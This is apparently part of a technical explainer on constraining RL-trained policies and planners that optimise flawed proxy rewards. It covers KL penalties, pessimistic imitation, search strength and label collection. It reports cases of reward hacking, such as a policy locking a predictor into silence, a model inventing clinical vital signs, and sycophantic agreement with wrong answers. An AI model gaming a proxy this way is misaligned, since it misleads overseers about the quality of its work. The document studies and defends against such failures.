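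The experiment shows that a policy can use a small KL budget to lock a predictor into simple behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the people whose writing the model imitates would not have behaved this way. A 10-nat budget could make behaviour found in one in 22,000 conversations nearly certain. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of the teaching conversations in the training data looked like this, but they didn't examine the data, and scraped transcripts may contain many blank turns.

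Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment also doesn't test the theory's claim that high-reward policies are simple in general. The policy also went silent without an unprecedented event happening first. The evidence comes from six trained policies, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

### Pessimism about what the trusted policy might do

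Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor's average over models with a minimum, which they describe as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new reference keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it.

Suppose two models of a plant operator remain plausible, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

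| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the valve | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 70% |
| Wait | 5% | 28% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Disable the alarm | 0% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% |

A policy that always disables the alarm has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats when the reference is the average. When the reference is the minimum, the divergence is infinite, so no finite budget allows that policy. The minimum probabilities add up to 75%, and the remaining 25% of the time, the system asks the operator what to do.

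The guarantee assumes that the set of plausible models includes the true demonstrator. The minimum over those models then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy's KL from the minimum is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator. Any policy within b nats of the minimum is therefore also within b nats of the demonstrator.

The set includes every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true demonstrator's starting weight, the demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which introduced this imitator, recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude below that starting weight. Developers would have to estimate the weight, since they don't know the true demonstrator. A smaller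 α is safer but keeps more models in the set, which makes disagreement and requests for help more likely.

Requests for help become rarer over time. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite, so the probability can exceed any fixed level, such as 10%, only a finite number of times.

Nobody has tested this remedy, because computing the minimum over a broad set of models is intractable. A group of separately trained networks could replace the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where failures could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also doesn't rule out the demonstrator's own faults. If the operator disables the alarm once in 22,000 shifts, a KL budget of 10 nats may allow a policy to do so on almost every shift.

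Optimising against an imitator is more dangerous than imitation itself because it can make the imitator's rare actions routine. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

Some replies question how useful such a close constraint would be. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper, also called *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit very capable systems, but they expect that performance somewhat above human level is still possible.

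David Johnston replies that if a system can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, though he notes that normal does not mean safe. A counterargument in another comment is that reward can be extrapolated further, since people can recognise a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken. This is a real drawback of the remedy, which cannot distinguish unfamiliar steps towards a good result from unfamiliar steps towards a bad one.

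Johnston also compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. He suggests applying the KL penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, because a strange conversation might look ordinary token by token but odd in summary. He says this idea needs testing.

### Whether data coverage fails in the same way

Pessimism about value estimates has a similar weakness, because a behaviour can be well represented in the data and still be unsafe. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a human driver who sometimes breaks rules the learner should follow, by speeding or straying from the lane.

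Suppose 1% of the recorded drives on a road involve speeding, and the proxy rewards early arrival. With 1,000 recordings and two possible actions, the Hoeffding margin for speeding at 95% confidence is 0.47, which may be enough to discourage it. As with the mislabelled arm, more data shrinks the margin, which falls to 0.015 with a million recordings. The KL penalty stays the same, because a policy of always speeding has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the recorded drivers' policy in both cases.

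In new situations, pessimism can do better than a KL penalty towards a Bayesian predictor, because it gives the widest possible margin to an action with no records in a given state, however simple the action is. But the margin stays small if the features the learner uses to describe states leave out what has changed. For example, a driving system whose features don't show that the traffic lights have lost power would treat the junction as one it has seen thousands of times.

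## Choosing, checking and revising the constraint during training

To set a constraint, a developer needs to estimate the proxy's error on the outputs that optimisation will favour. Bakshi and Bose measured this error for robot planners that search against a learned reward, and used the measurement to derive a rule for how hard to search.

### Robot planners that exploit a learned reward

Each planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, it adds random noise to the policy's next 20 intended actions to produce 256 candidate plans, and simulates each one. A scorer, a small network trained on pairwise comparisons of recordings, gives each plan a score Ĵ. The planner weights the plans in proportion to exp(Ĵ/λ) and executes the first action of their weighted average. These weights are the KL-regularised optimum with β = λ and equal weights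 as the reference, so lowering the temperature λ puts more weight on the highest-scoring plans.

The tasks include halfcheetah and hopping, with 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons each, and two robot-arm tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. For the arm tasks, a program that makes occasional mistakes labelled up to 2,000 pairs, and Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs. The table gives average true returns for gentle search (λ = 3) and hard search (λ = 0.01).

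| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

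With the human labels, hard search on the drawer earned 76% less than the cloned policy, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict this failure. The human-labelled drawer scorer had the highest accuracy of all the scorers, at 0.97, and the lowest was 0.75.

The labeller had agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where he had a preference, but had called 55 of the 300 pairs ties. When Bakshi and Bose labelled all 300 pairs according to the true ranking, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 close pairs he had called ties, it never did, even though the other 245 labels were all correct. The planner chooses among plans that differ only slightly, so it needs a scorer that ranks close cases correctly.

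Held-out accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a scorer ranks the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the proposals' true returns. The hopping scorer's per-step correlation was higher on the proposals (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08).

Some of the losses have other causes. On the hopping task, hard search did worse than gentle search even with the true reward, because a 20-step plan can end before the fall it leads to. On a fifth task, opening a window, search helped at every number of labels tested.

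### When to stop searching

Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, and χ² the divergence of the plan weights from equal weights. By the χ² bound on extra error, the planner can guarantee a true gain of

(gain in average score) − σ · √χ²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the gain in score to √χ² times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the best the planner can do is not to search. If σ is smaller, maximising the guaranteed gain leads to the weights of a χ² penalty:

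w = max(0, (Ĵ − c)/λ), with λ chosen so that λ · √χ² = σ

Here the cutoff c is set so that the weights average 1. Bakshi and Bose prove that these weights are worst-case optimal, meaning no other weights guarantee a larger gain against every error of spread σ. The condition is easy to check, because λ · √χ² is the standard deviation of max(0, Ĵ − c) across the proposals. The planner lowers λ, which raises the cutoff, until this standard deviation falls to σ.

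Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The rule puts the cutoff about 0.25 above the average score, so about 40% of the plans keep some weight, and it guarantees a gain of 0.53. The single best of 256 plans would score about 2.8 above the average, but √χ² would be 16, so the guarantee would be 2.8 − 0.5 × 16, or about −5.2. Executing the top plan is safe in the worst case only if σ is below about 0.18, which means a correlation above 0.98 between the scores and the true returns.

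Protecting against the worst case usually means a smaller average gain. In a test on 2,042 states, the rule used the true error spread and never lost true return. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but in every setting it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return in its worst state. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to encounter such a state.

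The theorem also covers only the choice among plans at one state. On the plate task, hard search chose plans that were better than average over their 20 steps, but the episodes still turned out worse.

### Estimating the error from 100 pairs

To estimate σ, Bakshi and Bose take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and find the share, q, that the scorer ranks in the correct order. For normally distributed returns, the correlation between score and true return is

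ρ = sin( π · (q − 1/2) )

and σ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the scorer ranks 75% of the pairs correctly, ρ is 0.71 and σ is also 0.71 of the scores' spread. At 50% or below, the planner doesn't search.

This was the safest method in the study. With 500 synthetic labels, it succeeded in all 50 runs on the drawer and plate tasks, while hard search with the same scorers succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. However, it earned only 86–94% of the return that the cloned policy earned without search on these two tasks, so the rule limited the damage from a poor scorer but gained nothing from it. On hopping, it beat the cloned policy, 539 to 502. On the window task, where search helped, its caution reduced the gain.

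With only 100 pairs, the estimate is rough. If the scorer ranks 75 of them correctly, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.87. Using the lower bound reduces the risk of searching too hard.

A more serious weakness is that the rule can't detect a bias that the labeller shares with the scorer. In the results above, the 100 pairs were ranked by true return, which nobody has for a deployed robot. When one author ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on his own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in every run. Independent labelling mistakes make the rule more cautious, but shared mistakes make the scorer look more accurate than it is. Both authors also marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, which left mostly easy pairs, and correcting for this raised the first author's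 result to 10 of 10 runs.

### Setting the strength for a trained policy

A developer training a policy can follow similar steps, with responses in place of plans, starting with the form of the penalty. A χ² term limits rare, badly overrated responses far better than KL alone, and clipping the proxy to a known range helps with either. In the planners, though, χ² and KL weights gave similar true returns when they moved the same distance from the proposals. The χ² weights helped mainly by moving less, so the form of the penalty probably won't make up for a badly chosen strength.

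The gain limit gives a starting value for β. Suppose the developer expects a proxy gain of at most 0.2 on a one-step task and wants to keep any one-in-a-million behaviour below 1%, which requires a KL below about 0.08 nats. The KL is at most the proxy gain divided by β, so β = 2.5 is enough. The developer can then lower β in stages and collect fresh labels on the policy's own responses at each stage. The covariance identity implies that loosening the penalty stops helping when proxy and true reward are no longer positively correlated on those responses.

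These labels need to be graded scores, because rankings can hide responses that are rare but very bad. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, true reward peaks at β ≈ 1.18, where the correlation is zero. Yet if the developer draws pairs of responses at that point, the proxy correctly ranks 94% of the pairs that differ in quality, because only 1.1% of responses are of the badly overrated kind. The sine formula would convert 94% into a correlation of 0.98, so the developer would keep loosening the penalty. Even graded labels help only if the sample is large enough to include some of the bad responses.

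Three other records are useful during training. The first is the total KL of each response from the original reference, since a small average per token can add up to a large total in a long response. The second is accuracy by difficulty. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with a rule-based reward and no penalty, accuracy between steps 250 and 1,000 rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. The third is a sample of high-scoring outputs for people to read. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a response to a Thai maths question that mixed English and Chinese, although an automatic language detector rated it more than 99.999% Thai.

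### Resetting the reference

As a policy moves away from a fixed reference, the KL penalty can outweigh the reward, and learning stalls. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on prolonged training of reasoning models, deals with this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resetting the optimiser's state.

If every stage reaches its regularised optimum, each one multiplies the previous policy by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. After k stages, the policy is proportional to

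π_ref(a) · exp( k · r̂(a)/β )

This is the optimum of a single run with coefficient β/k, as Ackermann and colleagues point out. Resets therefore loosen the constraint, and with repeated resets the policy approaches the proxy's unconstrained optimum however large β is.

A log that records only the KL from the latest reference may not show this. In the three-response example, four stages at β = 2 give true rewards of 0.132, 0.142, about 0 and −0.63. During the fourth stage, the KL from the latest reference reaches only 0.13 nats, but the KL from the original policy is 1.20 nats.

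*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) argues for resets when the reward is correct. A penalty for moving away from the original model must be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty doesn't stop training from losing some of the best responses. The paper proves that resets preserve the original model's coverage of those responses, and that the policy converges to the optimum, as long as training solves each stage accurately enough. With a flawed proxy, the policy would converge to the proxy's optimum instead, and the preserved coverage would include any wrong answers that the proxy rates as highly as correct ones.

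In practice, resets can still improve true reward, because training rarely reaches the optimum and the result depends on the path it takes. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% under a fixed KL penalty. At the point where theory predicts the same optimum for both, runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the reference fixed also helped, but less.

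Their explanation is that long stages let the policy settle on flat regions of the proxy, where small policy changes barely affect the score and where the proxy was more accurate. The training gradient kept shrinking after the reward had levelled off, so they reset every 200 steps instead of as soon as progress stopped. However, resets made almost no difference to the best-performing model on the summarising task, and on a general instruction-following task the largest model did worse with resets than with a fixed penalty (49.2% against 52.8%).

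*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* uses a reset and a KL penalty late in training, when the reward pushes the model to reason almost entirely in the target language. Removing both substantially reduced performance, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Penalising only some samples or large gradients

A KL penalty on every sample also holds back good changes. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators and apply the penalty only where they have reason to doubt the proxy. To find these cases, they compare the proxy with two auxiliary reward models. For each image, they compute the share of the batch it beats under the proxy and subtract the average share it beats under the auxiliary models. They penalize the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps. They also reset the reference when the KL passes a threshold or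 after a fixed number of steps.

In one experiment, the proxy was GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. The table compares it with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training method | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on all samples, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
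| Selective penalty with resets, β = 0.04 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| The same, with a bonus for diverse images | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain on the proxy and prevented most of the loss on HPSv3, but the images still scored below the starting model's. The ordinary penalty did better on HPSv3 and worse on the proxy. The better choice depends on how much the developer values what GenEval measures. A selective penalty also misses any mistake that the auxiliary models share with the proxy, much as the planner's calibration misses a shared bias.

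*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* uses a verifier as a gate, applying its penalty only to responses the verifier marks correct. When none of the policy's sampled responses to a prompt passes, the correction based on those responses drops out, leaving a term that pulls the policy towards the reference's correct responses. The pull is therefore strongest where the policy is failing. If the verifier accepts wrong answers, the penalty also preserves those.

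The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues favours policies with small gradients, rather than policies close to a reference. They compute the usual gradient, take a small trial step along it, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. They use the difference to change the policy so that the gradient shrinks. In one set-up, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses. On the instruction-following task, the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons with the largest model, against 52.8% for a KL penalty.

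A developer can also log the gradient and treat a sudden rise as a warning, though a steady gradient doesn't rule out the broad errors that this penalty misses.

### Where to collect new labels

None of these changes to the penalty corrects the proxy. In the planner study, labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 pairs, ran the planner against it, and labelled 250 more pairs from the resulting episodes. Hard search then had a return of 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Subtracting one standard deviation of disagreement among five scorers raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898 and about as high as with 2,000 labels from the original data.

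Dandapanthula and colleagues develop this idea for language models whose developers can afford only a few expert labels. They bound the regularised regret by the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution, multiplied by a coverage factor: the largest ratio of any policy that training might produce to that distribution. Their method, envelope sampling, makes the worst-case factor as small as possible in three steps:

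1. Optimise the model against the current judge, without deploying the result.
2. Sample outputs from the optimised model, giving extra weight to its less likely outputs, and have experts label them.
3. Correct the judge using these labels, and train again from the original model.

They tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. Another language model stood in for the experts and labelled eight notes for each correction. When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. With envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%.

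A second test used trivia questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. The envelope labels worked better because half of them were on wrong answers, compared with about 3% of the labels from the original model.

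The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's reward, an assumption that Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically can't verify. The first step also creates a policy that exploits the judge's faults, so for systems that act in the world, that step belongs in a simulator.

### When developers keep, weaken or drop the KL term

Published training reports suggest that the choice depends mainly on the type of reward. Ackermann and colleagues name the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among those who dropped the KL term for rule-based rewards so the model could move further from its starting point. They cite Kimi K2 as a case where developers kept the term for stability.

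Their own experiments on school maths problems show why the type of reward matters. With a rule-based reward, a KL penalty lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With a language model as the judge, it raised a larger model's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. They didn't tune β in these runs, so a better value might have reduced the drop in accuracy in the first case.

*Scaling Up RL* keeps the penalty, although other groups had argued that models naturally diverge from their starting point when they learn to reason at length. The report finds that this argument often applies to base models without supervised fine-tuning. In its own training, the penalty kept the policy's outputs varied, stabilised learning and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards. Resets kept the penalty from blocking further progress.

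A developer may therefore "use KL" without keeping the model near its original reference. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* classes the objectives used for the Kimi models as methods that regularise towards the most recent policy. Few developers have published their reasons for choosing a constraint, and most of these accounts date from 2025, so they are better evidence of the arguments for each choice than of how common it is.

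Keeping the KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking when the judge is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason before scoring. The trained model showed similar reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, with no penalty and with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. The training judge, unlike the one for the maths problems, had no correct answers to compare against, which may explain why the penalty helped only on the maths problems.

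### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The proxy reward rises while an independent evaluator's scores level off or fall | Return to the checkpoint that the evaluator scored highest, and label the current policy's outputs before training further |
| Proxy and true reward show no positive correlation on the current policy's outputs | Stop optimising against this proxy until new labels have corrected it |
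| The same people, or the same judge, supplied both the training labels and the checks | Have an independent evaluator grade a new sample |
| Checks on the reference policy's outputs find no errors | Optimise a test policy against the proxy, and label its outputs as well |
| KL from the latest reference is small, but KL from the original keeps growing | Postpone further resets until fresh labels show that true reward is still rising |
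| The KL penalty outweighs the reward and learning stalls | Check true reward first, then lower β or reset the reference if it is still improving |
| The proxy rates some outputs much higher than other reward models do | Penalise those outputs more strongly, and label a sample of them |
| The training gradient rises suddenly | Read the highest-scoring outputs, and consider a gradient penalty or an earlier checkpoint |
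| Average accuracy rises while accuracy on hard prompts falls | Compare checkpoints by difficulty, and strengthen the regularisation |
| A planner's predicted return for the episodes it executes falls as search gets harder | Raise the temperature, or run the cloned policy without search |
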